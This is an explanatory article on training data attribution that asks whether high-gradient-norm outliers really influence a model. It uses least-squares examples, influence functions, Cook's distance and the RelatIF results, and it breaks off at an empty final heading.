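# High-gradient-norm outliers in training data: real influence or artifact?

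## What a gradient norm is and which methods depend on it

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its errors on those examples become small. Once a network is partly trained, most examples require only a slight adjustment, but a few would require a very large one. Those few are called high-gradient-norm outliers, and they matter because several common techniques for judging training data rank them at or near the top.

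Some proposals would pay musicians when their recordings influence a generated piece of music, and influence scores could be used to divide the payment. But *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found a few training items that rank as most influential for almost every output, which is usually explained by their large gradients. Either these items really do shape almost everything the model produces, or their scores mostly reflect something else about them.

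### Loss, gradient and norm

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes outputs three probabilities for each photograph, which add up to 1. The loss is a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the photograph's label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the labeled class.

The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Training moves the parameters a small step the other way:

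$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. The gradient for a single photograph is called the per-example gradient. Its direction gives which parameters should move and in what proportion. Its length, the gradient norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

For the last layer of a classifier there is an exact formula, which Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, derived:

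$$\|g\|^2 = \Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y\Big)\,\|z\|^2$$

The $p_i$ are the predicted probabilities, $p_y$ is the probability of the labeled class, and $z$ is the list of features passed to the last layer. The bracket is the squared length of the error vector, which is the predicted probabilities minus the label (written as 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others). Three cases show how it behaves.

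| Prediction (cat, dog, fox) | Label | Loss | Length of error vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | cat | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | cat | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | dog | 4.61 | 1.39 |

The first and last rows could be the same photograph with the same features but different labels, yet the gradient in the last row is about 57 times as long. It is longer because the model is confident in the wrong class, so nearly all of the probability has to move to the labeled class. In the first row the model is confident and right, so there is almost nothing to correct.

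The error vector can be no longer than $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The feature factor $\|z\|$ is unbounded, and doubling it doubles the gradient norm for a given error vector, whatever the label. A large gradient norm may therefore come from a bad prediction or from large features, and the norm alone does not separate the two. The norm also changes during training, so it describes an example only at a given point in training. Once a network has memorized a mislabeled photograph, it predicts the wrong label with confidence, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing.

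### Four families of ranking methods

Training data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given output, the query. The most direct method is to retrain the model without each example in turn, but *Concept Influence* (2026) says this takes too much compute even for small models. Most methods in use rely on gradients instead, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites one that scales to models with 70 billion parameters. The simplest to follow is TracIn, which *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives from a single training step. A step of size $\eta$ on training example $a$, whose loss has gradient $g_a$, changes the parameters by $-\eta\, g_a$. To a first approximation, the loss on query $b$ then falls by $\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$, the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. The practical version of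 TracIn sums this quantity over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

A dot product is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$g_a \cdot g_b = \|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

For a given query and checkpoint, $\|g_b\|$ is the same for every training example, so a training example can rank high either because its gradient aligns with the query's or because its gradient is large. Using the ratio from the table, suppose one example's gradient is 57 times as large as another's. The larger one scores 1.14 even if it is nearly unrelated to the query (cosine 0.02), while the smaller one scores 1.00 with perfect alignment. Garima and colleagues noticed that misclassified training examples came up as strong influences on many different test examples, and they filtered them out of the lists they displayed. Influence functions add a correction for the curvature of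 the loss but keep the training gradient as a factor. If the query is the training example itself, the cosine is 1 and the TracIn score, called self-influence, becomes a sum of squared norms. Normalized influence, by contrast, keeps only the cosine.

Data valuation gives each example a number for its contribution to overall performance. The best-known definition is Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, took over from the theory of cooperative games:

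$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The Shapley value of a training example is the improvement in model performance from adding it to a subset of the other examples, averaged over subsets of every size. Suppose the training set is two identical photographs, and either one raises accuracy from 50 to 90 percent, but the second adds nothing. Removing one photograph leaves accuracy unchanged, so each has a leave-one-out value of zero. Each has a Shapley value of 20 points, the average of 40 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second. This definition doesn't involve gradients, and Ghorbani and Zou treat the learning algorithm and the performance score as black boxes. A mislabeled example that lowers accuracy gets a negative value, so it ranks at the bottom by value even though it may rank at the top by gradient norm.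 Computing the exact value requires exponentially many subsets, so in practice people estimate it, and some estimators use gradients, including one from Ghorbani and Zou. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains that a later method, In-Run Data Shapley, relies on a Taylor expansion during training.

Data pruning, which aims to train on part of the data with little loss of accuracy, uses the gradient norm directly as a score for choosing which examples to keep. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) proposed two scores, both estimated by averaging over ten training runs. GraNd is the expected gradient norm of an example at a chosen point in training, and EL2N is the expected length of its error vector. For a single run, EL2N is the square root of the bracket in the last-layer formula, without the feature factor. The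 paper justifies GraNd by showing that removing an example from a training step changes the rate at which the loss on any other example falls by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm. An example with a small norm therefore has a small immediate effect, but one with a large norm does not necessarily have a large effect, since, as Paul and colleagues note, large gradients may cancel each other out. Related methods choose examples batch by batch during training, and often use the loss in place of the norm. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2021) states that the loss is much easier to compute and correlates with the gradient norm.

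In active learning, the model chooses which examples people should label next, so the true gradient can't be computed yet. One old criterion averages the norm over all possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities. BADGE, the method of Ash and colleagues, treats the model's top prediction as correct and computes the gradient from that label. The resulting norm is a lower bound on the norm that any other label would give. BADGE then picks examples whose gradients are long and point in different directions. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) still includes it in tests on hate speech in TikTok comments. Because BADGE doesn't use the true label, a long gradient signals that the model is unsure, as in the second row of the table, rather than that it is wrong. A photograph that the model confidently misreads gets a gradient of only 0.024 times its feature length, as in the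 first row, so BADGE will most likely not pick it.

### Four sorts of high-norm example

Some examples have large gradients because their labels are wrong. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes random label errors from mistakes that people are likely to make, such as labeling a car as a truck. It puts inputs from a different source, such as a picture of a dog in a collection of handwritten digits, in a separate category. These inputs can also count as mislabeled here, since no digit is the right label for a dog.

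Rare but valid cases are another sort, such as a correctly labeled car photographed from an odd angle, with few or no similar pictures in the training data. Seedat and colleagues argue against discarding these by default and suggest that one may even want to collect more of them. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) argue in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* that learning an unusual input lowers the average test loss less than learning a typical input with the same training loss, because the unusual input has few neighbors in the test data. Both positions can be right, because a model can do without these examples if the goal is average accuracy but needs them if it has to classify rare cases correctly.

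Other cases are ambiguous or unlearnable because the input doesn't determine the label. Mindermann and colleagues mention images from the web, whose accompanying text is rarely an accurate description. The gradient stays large unless the model memorizes the individual case, because nothing it could learn from other examples would reduce it.

The last kind are ordinary examples with gradients inflated by format or length. If a language model's loss is summed over the words of an answer, a long answer adds up many contributions. If the loss is averaged, the only word of a one-word answer carries the full weight. Neither effect depends on the answer's content. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains that LESS, a method for selecting training data for language models, compares gradients by cosine to keep answer length from dominating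 through the norm.

One would correct the first, keep the second, perhaps drop the third and rescale the fourth, but all four can have the same norm, so the norm alone cannot distinguish them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, made the general point that a measure of difficulty has to separate noise from other kinds of challenging example.

### The question

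Does a high score predict a counterfactual effect, on which behavior, and in which direction?

An example's counterfactual effect is the change in a model's behavior when someone retrains it without that example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) expresses the effect on a query's loss as the loss after retraining without the example minus the loss with it. "Real influence" here means this counterfactual effect, though other meanings are possible. TracIn, for instance, estimates how much the loss on a query fell whenever training used the example. Such a score can describe the training run accurately and still predict nothing about removal, because the model would have learned the same thing from other examples. Garima and colleagues even consider removal the worse test when the data contain near copies. But anyone who deletes, pays for or prunes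 data is deciding whether to include it at all, and removal is the relevant comparison for that decision.

The effect of a single training example is hard to measure because training is partly random. Two models trained on the same data differ, and that variation can hide the example's effect. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating the effect to within $\sigma$ requires retraining a number of models that grows as $1/\sigma^2$. Researchers therefore often remove many high-scoring examples at once. Han and colleagues, for example, removed 3,000 of 30,000 music segments and compared the result with removing 3,000 random ones.

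The behavior must be specified because a training example can affect one behavior and not another. A mislabeled photograph may determine the network's answer for that photograph without changing its accuracy on anything else. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists three things an attribution must specify: the behavior to be explained, the training items that get the credit, and the measure of influence. Influence also depends on the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a study of training examples that make language models misaligned, found that the most and least influential examples differed between models.

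A norm is never negative, so GraNd gives the same score to a helpful example and a harmful one if their gradients are equally long. The dot product, however, has a sign. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a step on the training example lowers the loss on the query if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. Lengthening a training gradient scales the dot product without changing its sign, so the same outlier can rank among the most helpful examples for one query and the most harmful for another.

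Researchers have gathered several kinds of evidence. They have derived the conditions under which a large gradient implies a large effect, read the highest-ranked examples, and measured what increases the gradient norm when an example's content stays fixed. They have also planted errors and known sources in training data to see whether the scores find them, and retrained models without selected examples. Others have used the scores for pruning and active learning, and some teams have observed how outliers affect a model during training.

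## When a large gradient means a large effect

In least-squares regression, a formula lets you compute the exact effect of deleting a training example without retraining the model. The effect depends on the example's gradient norm and its position relative to the rest of the data, and the position can matter more.

### Least squares

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$, with loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta x)^2$. The gradient is $-e\,x$, where the residual $e = y - \theta x$ is the label minus the prediction. The gradient's size is the size of the residual times the size of the input, much as in the last-layer formula for classifiers.

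Suppose there are six training examples. Four are copies of (1, 1), A = (1, 3) has the wrong label, and B = (5, 10) lies far from the others. The products $xy$ sum to 57 and the squares $x^2$ sum to 30, so the total loss is smallest at $\theta = 57/30 = 1.9$.

| Example | Residual | Gradient size | Leverage | First-order estimate | True change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), each | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
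| A = (1, 3) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.037 | 0.038 |
| B = (5, 10) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.083 | 0.5 |

Removing A lowers the slope to 1.862, and removing B lowers it to 1.4. Gradient size ranks A and B correctly but understates the difference between their effects. B's gradient is 2.3 times as large as A's, but removing B changes the slope 13 times as much. Loss is a worse guide, because B has the lowest loss of the six examples (0.125, compared with 0.605 for A).

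Leverage explains the gap. In this model it is $h = x^2/\sum x^2$. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, interpret it as the influence of a label on its own fitted value. Raising B's label by 1 would raise the prediction at B by 0.83, while the same change to A's label would raise the prediction at A by only 0.03. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and sums to the number of parameters $p$ over the $n$ training examples, so its average is $p/n$. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any example with leverage above twice that, which is 0.33 here. Leverage doesn't depend on the labels, so A's is as low as that of its correctly labeled neighbors.

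For any number of parameters, the exact change on deleting example $i$ is

$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{(-i)} = \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i\, e_i}{1-h_i}$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$. Apart from its sign, $x_i e_i$ is the gradient, and $X^\top X$ is the curvature of the total loss. For B, the gradient divided by the curvature is 2.5/30 = 0.083. The factor $1/(1-h)$ is 6, which brings the result to 0.5. For A the factor is only 1.03.

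The factor corrects for how much fitting shrinks B's gradient. The line that fits the other five examples has a slope of 1.4 and predicts 7 at $x = 5$, so it misses B's label by 3. With B in the training set, the line moves toward B until it misses by 0.5, a sixth as much, and the gradient shrinks in proportion. A gradient measured after training therefore reflects the remaining error, but much of B's effect is in the error that fitting removed.

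A high-leverage example affects the fit only if it also has an error. If B's label were 7, B would lie exactly on the line that best fits the other five examples, and deleting it would not change the fit, although its leverage would still be 0.83. In an example from Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), adding a remote point that continued the trend moved the slope from 1.96 to 2.00. Adding a point that had unremarkable coordinates but broke the trend moved it to 1.69.

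In real data, the example with the larger gradient norm can have the smaller effect on the fit. Hoaglin and Welsch fitted the strength of ten wood beams to their specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 6 had the largest residual, 0.450, but a leverage of only 0.148, while beam 4 had a residual of −0.167 and a leverage of 0.604. In the original units of the data, the gradient for beam 6 is three times as long as the gradient for beam 4. Yet removing beam 4 moved each of the three coefficients by about one standard error, while removing beam 6 moved them by only 0.3 to 0.4 standard errors.

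### Cook's distance, and groups that hide each other

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined error and leverage in a single number, which statisticians now call Cook's distance:

$$D_i = \frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the noise variance, estimated from the residuals. The distance measures how far deleting the example moves all the fitted parameters together, relative to their uncertainty. In the six-point data, the distance is 0.05 for A and 8.0 for B, and deleting B is enough to move the slope outside its 95 percent confidence interval.

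Very different examples can have the same Cook's distance. Of Cook's four hypothetical points, one has a residual of 1 standard error and a leverage of 0.9, and another has a residual of 5.2 standard errors and a leverage of 0.25, but deleting either has the same overall impact. In a dataset on US employment from 1947 to 1962, the most influential year was 1951, which had neither the largest standardized residual (1956 did) nor the highest leverage.

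Deleting one example at a time can miss the effect of a group. Adding a second copy of B to the six-point data raises the slope to 1.945. The line then passes closer to both copies, so each has a gradient of 1.36 instead of 2.5. Removing one copy changes the slope by 0.045, but removing both changes it by 0.545, about six times the sum of the separate effects. Course notes from Dalhousie University show that when $r$ examples share the same inputs, none of them can have a leverage above $1/r$, so the usual check for remote points also fails. A large training set may contain many near copies, which can have a large effect as a group even when each has a small gradient and a small effect on its own.

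### No gradient and a full effect

A second input $z$, which is 1 for A and 0 for the other five examples, gives A a feature of its own. This input has its own parameter $\varphi$, so the model now predicts $\theta x + \varphi z$. Training fits the other five examples with $\theta = 54/29 = 1.862$ and sets $\varphi$ to 1.138, which makes the prediction for A exactly 3. A's residual and gradient are therefore 0, and its leverage is 1. Hoaglin and Welsch write that the model "dedicates a parameter" to such an observation.

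Deleting A leaves nothing in the data to determine $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ starts at 0, it stays there during training, and the prediction for A drops from 3 to 1.862. The shared slope does not change. A therefore completely determines its own prediction without affecting predictions for the other examples, and its gradient norm after training does not reflect this. The deletion formula gives 0/0, and Cook warns that his distance is essentially undefined in such extreme cases.

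A small penalty on large parameters, like the weight decay common in network training, makes the case less extreme, but the first-order estimate is still far too small. With a penalty of $0.005\,\varphi^2$, A has a residual of 0.011 and a gradient norm of 0.016. The first-order estimate of its effect on its own prediction is 0.011, and the true effect is 1.127, about a hundred times as large.

A large neural network may have enough spare parameters to treat many examples in this way. A combination of parameters, rather than a single one, can come to fit one mislabeled photograph and have little effect on other examples. Once the network has memorized the wrong label, the loss and gradient for the photograph are close to zero, but the network's prediction may depend entirely on that photograph being in the training set. A search for high-norm outliers at the end of training would then miss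 it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call the general problem the low-loss penalty. Estimators that use loss gradients implicitly rank confidently predicted training examples as uninfluential. To show this, they trained a network to separate frogs from airplanes on 10,000 clean images and added 150 handwritten zeros to the airplane class. A network has little trouble learning zeros among frogs and airplanes, so their losses should be low, and yet they are the obvious source of its answers on new handwritten zeros. The existing estimators consistently failed to rank them as highly influential on those answers. Dividing out the size of the training gradients improved the detection score by a factor of up to 25. (The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards putting the right examples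 at the top of a ranking.)

In this experiment, normalizing the gradients helped mainly by adding examples that belonged on the list, rather than by removing ones that did not.

### Influence functions

Most models have no exact formula for the effect of deleting a training example, so influence functions estimate it. The method is to reduce the example's weight gradually and follow the minimum of the loss as it moves.

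Write $g_i(w)$ for the gradient of training example $i$ at parameters $w$. At a minimum of the total loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. If example $a$ gets the weight $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, the new minimum $w_\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$\sum_i g_i(w_\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\, g_a(w_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} = g_a$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the total loss. The minimum therefore starts to move at the rate $H^{-1}g_a$. Full deletion means $\varepsilon = 1$, so the estimated change in the parameters is $H^{-1}g_a$ itself, and the estimated change in the loss on query $b$ is

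$$I(a,b) = g_b^\top H^{-1} g_a$$

A positive value means that the loss on the query would rise without the example, so the example helps.

In the six-point data, the curvature $H$ is 30 and the estimate for B is 0.083, as shown in the table. The derivation holds the curvature fixed, but deleting B also removes the 25 that B contributes to it. Dividing the gradient by the remaining curvature gives 2.5/5 = 0.5, the true answer. Multiplying the estimate by $1/(1-h)$ makes the same correction.

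Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, applied the correction to modern attribution. They trained logistic regressions on features from image, email and audio datasets, removed between 0.1 and 5 percent of the examples, and compared the predicted changes with the results of refitting. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version came close to it. The gap was largest when there were few examples per parameter (one dataset had 1,800 images and 2,048 features), and it closed when they penalized large parameters heavily. They also added mislabeled outliers, such as an image of a car labeled as a truck, to a training set and estimated how removing each one would change the model's prediction for that image. Ordinary influence functions again tended to underestimate the change.

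Rescaling each example separately still ignores interactions within a group. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) therefore proposes also dividing the estimate by the fraction of the data that remains.

### Norm times cosine

When the curvature is positive in every direction, the estimate splits into the same three factors as the plain dot product:

$$I(a,b) = \|u_a\|\,\|u_b\|\cos(u_a,u_b), \qquad u = H^{-1/2}g$$

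The vector $u$ is the gradient with its component along each direction of curvature divided by the square root of that curvature. In least squares, self-influence, the squared length of $u_a$, equals $e^2h$, so it already includes the leverage $h$. Cook's distance is self-influence divided by $(1-h)^2$ and by a constant shared by all examples.

The correction for curvature can lengthen outliers further. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A typical example with a gradient of 2 in the steep direction gets a corrected length of 0.2. An atypical example with a gradient of only 1 in the flat direction gets a corrected length of 1, five times as much. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) explains that the gradients of common examples tend to lie in steep directions, where the data strongly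 determine the parameters. Outliers may point in flat directions, and trained networks have many of these. Removing an outlier can then shift the parameters a long way and affect test examples very different from it.

A single training example can rank first for many unrelated queries in this way. For example, 50 queries might have corrected gradients of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another. Each query has a matching training example whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's. One outlier's gradient has length 20 and a cosine of 0.1 with every query's. For each query, the match scores 0.9 and the outlier scores 2.0, so the outlier ranks first for all 50.

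This is geometrically possible because the squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, and here they sum to 0.5. In general, an outlier $R$ times as long as the matching examples can outscore even perfect matches on any number of perpendicular queries below $R^2$ at once. For an outlier ten times as long, that is up to 99 queries.

The outlier's 50 first places may reflect real influence. If the estimate is accurate, deleting the outlier would raise the loss on each query more than deleting the match would. Deleting B, for example, changes every prediction by the same 26 percent. Normalized influence would rank each match above the outlier, 0.9 to 0.1, but it measures which training examples the model treats as similar to the query, not how much deleting them would change the loss. In the six-point data, A and B would have identical normalized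 scores for any query, although their effects differ by a factor of 13.

There is still a good practical reason to distrust long gradients, because they magnify small errors. An error of 0.05 in the outlier's cosine changes its score by 1.0, more than the entire score of a matching example. Methods for large language models compress the gradients and approximate the curvature, and both steps can introduce such errors. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these methods on language models and normalized the scores so that outliers with large gradients would not dominate. RelatIF, an earlier method, also divides by a measure of the training example's size. Both choices may well improve a list of relevant examples, but the resulting scores no longer estimate the effect of deleting an example.

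### What the one-step bound establishes

The bound behind GraNd follows from the same approximation as TracIn. If $g_j$ is the gradient of training example $j$ and $g_*$ that of any other example, leaving $j$ out of a step of size $\eta$ changes the drop in the other example's loss by $\eta\, g_*\cdot g_j$. The cosine is never larger than 1, so

$$|\eta\, g_*\cdot g_j| \;\le\; c\,\|g_j\|, \qquad c = \eta\,\|g_*\|$$

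Paul and colleagues prove this as a lemma. The constant $c$ depends on the other example but not on $j$, so they can rank training examples by the norm alone.

A large gradient raises the upper bound on an example's effect, but the effect itself can still be small. Suppose $g_*$ has length 1. An example with a gradient norm of 50 and a cosine of 0.01 has a bound of $50\eta$ but an actual effect of $0.5\eta$. An ordinary example with a norm of 1 and a cosine of 0.9 has a larger effect, $0.9\eta$, even though its bound is only $\eta$.

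Large gradients can also cancel. If we add the point (5, 4) to the six-point data, the slope becomes 1.4. The new point and B then have residuals of −3 and 3 and gradients of size 15, far larger than any others. Deleting either point moves the slope by 0.5, but deleting both leaves it at exactly 1.4. Someone who prunes by gradient norm would keep these two points above all others, even though the pair has no net effect on the fit.

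The bound also covers only one step, and later steps may undo the effect of an earlier one. In the version of the model where A has its own feature, A's effect on the shared slope $\theta$ is completely undone if training uses all six examples at each step and starts with both parameters at zero. Only A changes $\varphi$, so A's steps add up to the final value of $\varphi$, 1.138. A's gradient has the same component along $\theta$, so its steps also raise the shared slope by a total of 1.138. Yet the slope ends at 1.862 with or without A, because the other five examples contribute 0.724 when A is present and the full 1.862 when it is absent.

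Tracing the steps, as TracIn does, therefore only partly predicts the effect of deleting A. It captures A's effect on $\varphi$, which the gradient at the end of training misses. But it also assigns A a large share of the slope, even though deleting A would not change the slope.

### What is different in deep networks

Least squares has a convex loss with a single minimum, which the fit reaches exactly. A typical deep network has none of these properties. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites Bae and colleagues, who named three main sources of unreliability in influence functions: the result of training depends heavily on the random starting parameters, people add a correction to make the curvature matrix invertible, and they stop training before it converges.

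An appendix to *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) calls it a misconception that influence functions require a convex loss. A strict local minimum, where the loss rises in every direction, is enough, and the formula then predicts how that minimum will move. But large networks rarely have a strict minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the loss surfaces of these networks often have flat directions or directions that curve downward, so the formula is not well defined.

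The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Damping most affects outliers whose gradients lie in flat directions. Where the curvature is 0.001, the undamped formula multiplies the gradient by 1,000, and a damping of 0.1 reduces that factor to about 10. Where the curvature is 100, the same damping changes almost nothing. An outlier's rank can therefore depend on the value of $\lambda$, even though it was chosen for numerical convenience.

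Damping also changes what the formula estimates. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes Bae and colleagues' finding that practical influence calculations can track a "proximal" response, which is roughly how the model would change if an example were removed and the model adjusted while staying close to its current state. This response is meaningful even where it differs from the effect of actual retraining, so a high score may estimate it correctly and still be wrong about retraining from scratch.

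Stopping early causes a separate error. The derivation assumes that the gradients sum to zero, but they do not in a network that is still learning. Wei, Padhi and colleagues show in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) that the formula then needs an extra term, which most methods leave out. This term combines the example's curvature with the distance the model would still move if training continued. As a standard of comparison, they proposed training the finished model further with and without an example and measuring the difference. On tabular, image and text data, plain gradient products sometimes matched this standard well at first, but less well as the extra training went on. Influence functions were more stable but never as accurate as the plain products at their best.

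Multiple minima are harder to correct for, because removing an example can send training to a different minimum. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) calls this basin hopping and points out that a local approximation cannot predict it. Fixing the random seed does not necessarily help. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues write in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training can be chaotic even with all the randomness fixed, and that deleting one example can shift the step at which every later example appears.

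They argue that influence functions are better understood as predictions about many training runs than about one. On this view, an attribution method should predict how the distribution of models from repeated training changes when the example is removed. They prove that, if training lasts long enough with suitably shrinking steps, the sensitivity of the final parameters to an example's weight approaches the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. In their experiments, influence functions worked better on practical tasks when interpreted this way than as predictions for a fixed seed.

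The proof does not require convexity, but it does require that the example's gradient have no component in the perfectly flat directions of the minimum. If the gradient has such a component, the sensitivity grows without limit as training continues. According to Dawid and colleagues, outliers are the examples whose gradients are most likely to point in flat or nearly flat directions, so the proof may be least likely to apply to the examples with the most extreme scores.

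The query can also be a source of error. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, trace the failures of influence functions on noisy training data to how they estimate the change in loss from a change in parameters. If the validation loss curves sharply around the trained parameters, a linear estimate of that change is poor even when the estimated parameters are accurate. Large gradients should make this error worse, since they imply larger changes in the parameters.

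Some newer methods don't use the curvature at the end of training to approximate influence. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses MAGIC, a method by Ilyas and Engstrom that differentiates through the entire training run with the initialization and data order held fixed. The derivative is exact if training is smooth enough, which depends on the training configuration, and *MathaMAGICal* found that the validity of the attributions depended on the training recipe. But even an exact derivative describes the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight, and deleting a high-leverage example is a large change. The fit to the six points is smooth and has a single minimum, yet the exact derivative for B is 0.083, a sixth of the effect of deleting B.

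## Which examples recur in the rankings

In theory, a training example with a large gradient can outrank close matches for many unrelated queries. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, found this pattern in trained models. They wanted to explain each prediction to users by showing the training examples that most influenced it. Influence functions kept returning the same mislabeled or unusual examples, even for queries that had little in common. These examples can help a developer find errors in the data, but they are of little use to someone trying to understand a particular prediction.

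In the paper that introduced RelatIF, an alternative to influence functions, one model guessed the language of origin of surnames. For the Russian name Vasyukov, influence functions returned Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, including Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai. RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Haryukov.

### A limit on how far the model may move

Barshan and colleagues suspected that outliers rank high because the usual score ignores how much an example changes the rest of the model. They therefore asked which training example would most change the loss on the query if the parameters could move only a small distance $\delta$.

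Changing the weight of training example $a$ by $\varepsilon$ moves the parameters a distance of about $|\varepsilon|\,\|H^{-1}g_a\|$ and changes the loss on query $b$ by about $|\varepsilon\, I(a,b)|$. The change in loss grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so it is largest when the parameters have moved the full distance, at $|\varepsilon| = \delta/\|H^{-1}g_a\|$. Substituting this value and dropping $\delta$, which is the same for every training example, gives the score

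$$\frac{I(a,b)}{\|H^{-1}g_a\|} = \|g_b\|\cos(g_b,\,H^{-1}g_a)$$

Since $\|g_b\|$ is fixed for a given query, the ranking depends only on the cosine between the query's gradient and the parameter change that the training example causes.

Their other version limits the change in the model's losses instead of its parameters. It requires the expected squared change in loss to stay below $\delta^2$, on examples whose labels come from the model's own predicted probabilities. In place of $H$ it uses the Fisher information matrix $F$, the average of $g g^\top$ over such examples. The expected squared change is then

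$$\varepsilon^2\, g_a^\top F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g g^\top]\,F^{-1} g_a = \varepsilon^2\, g_a^\top F^{-1} g_a = \varepsilon^2\, I(a,a)$$

and the same argument leads to

$$\frac{I(a,b)}{\sqrt{I(a,a)}} = \|u_b\|\cos(u_a,u_b)$$

This divides influence by the square root of self-influence. If $u$ is the gradient corrected with $F$ instead of $H$, the result is the norm-times-cosine product without the training example's norm.

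In the earlier example with 50 queries, this score ranks each match above the outlier. The outlier's corrected gradient is 20 times as long as a match's, so the outlier reaches the limit after losing a twentieth of the weight that a match can lose. RelatIF therefore compares deleting all of a match with deleting a small part of the outlier.

### How often the same examples came up

Barshan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Plain influence functions selected only 4,869 distinct images for the 50,000 places on these lists, and the model gave these images' labels a mean probability of 0.511. RelatIF selected 26,430 distinct images, with a mean probability of 0.928.

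CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and filling the places in the lists at random would use about 31,600 of them. RelatIF's lists come fairly close to that number, whereas each image on the plain influence-function lists appears about ten times on average. The gap was similar on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. The top example under influence functions had a mean probability of 0.168, compared with about 0.93 under RelatIF.

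Still, 4,869 images are almost a tenth of the training set, too many to describe as a handful of outliers topping every list. The count also doesn't show how often each image appeared, and a few hundred of them may account for most of the appearances.

### What happened when they deleted the top example

Barshan and colleagues measured actual effects with a logistic regression on MNIST and 100 random test images. For each test image, they deleted the training example that a method ranked first, retrained with the same random seed and recorded the changes.

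| Method that chose the deleted example | Rise in the query's loss | Distance the parameters moved | Change in training losses (root of summed squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, limit on parameters | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| RelatIF, limit on losses | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

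Deleting the top example in the plain ranking moved the model about ten times as far as deleting RelatIF's top example. The increase in the query's loss was only about a quarter larger, a difference well within the standard errors. Outliers therefore recur partly because they have a real effect, but that effect is not specific to the query. Deleting an outlier shifts the whole model, which changes the loss on many examples, including the query.

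The check used logistic regression, which has a convex loss, the setting where influence functions work best. There was no such test for the CIFAR-10 network. Some of the tenfold difference may also come from the outlier's own loss. In the six-point data, when the mislabeled example A had its own feature, deleting A moved a parameter a long way without changing any other prediction. The training losses in the last column probably include the deleted example's loss, which would rise sharply in such a case. But the query's loss rose too, so deleting the outlier affected at least some other examples.

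### Recurrence without gradients

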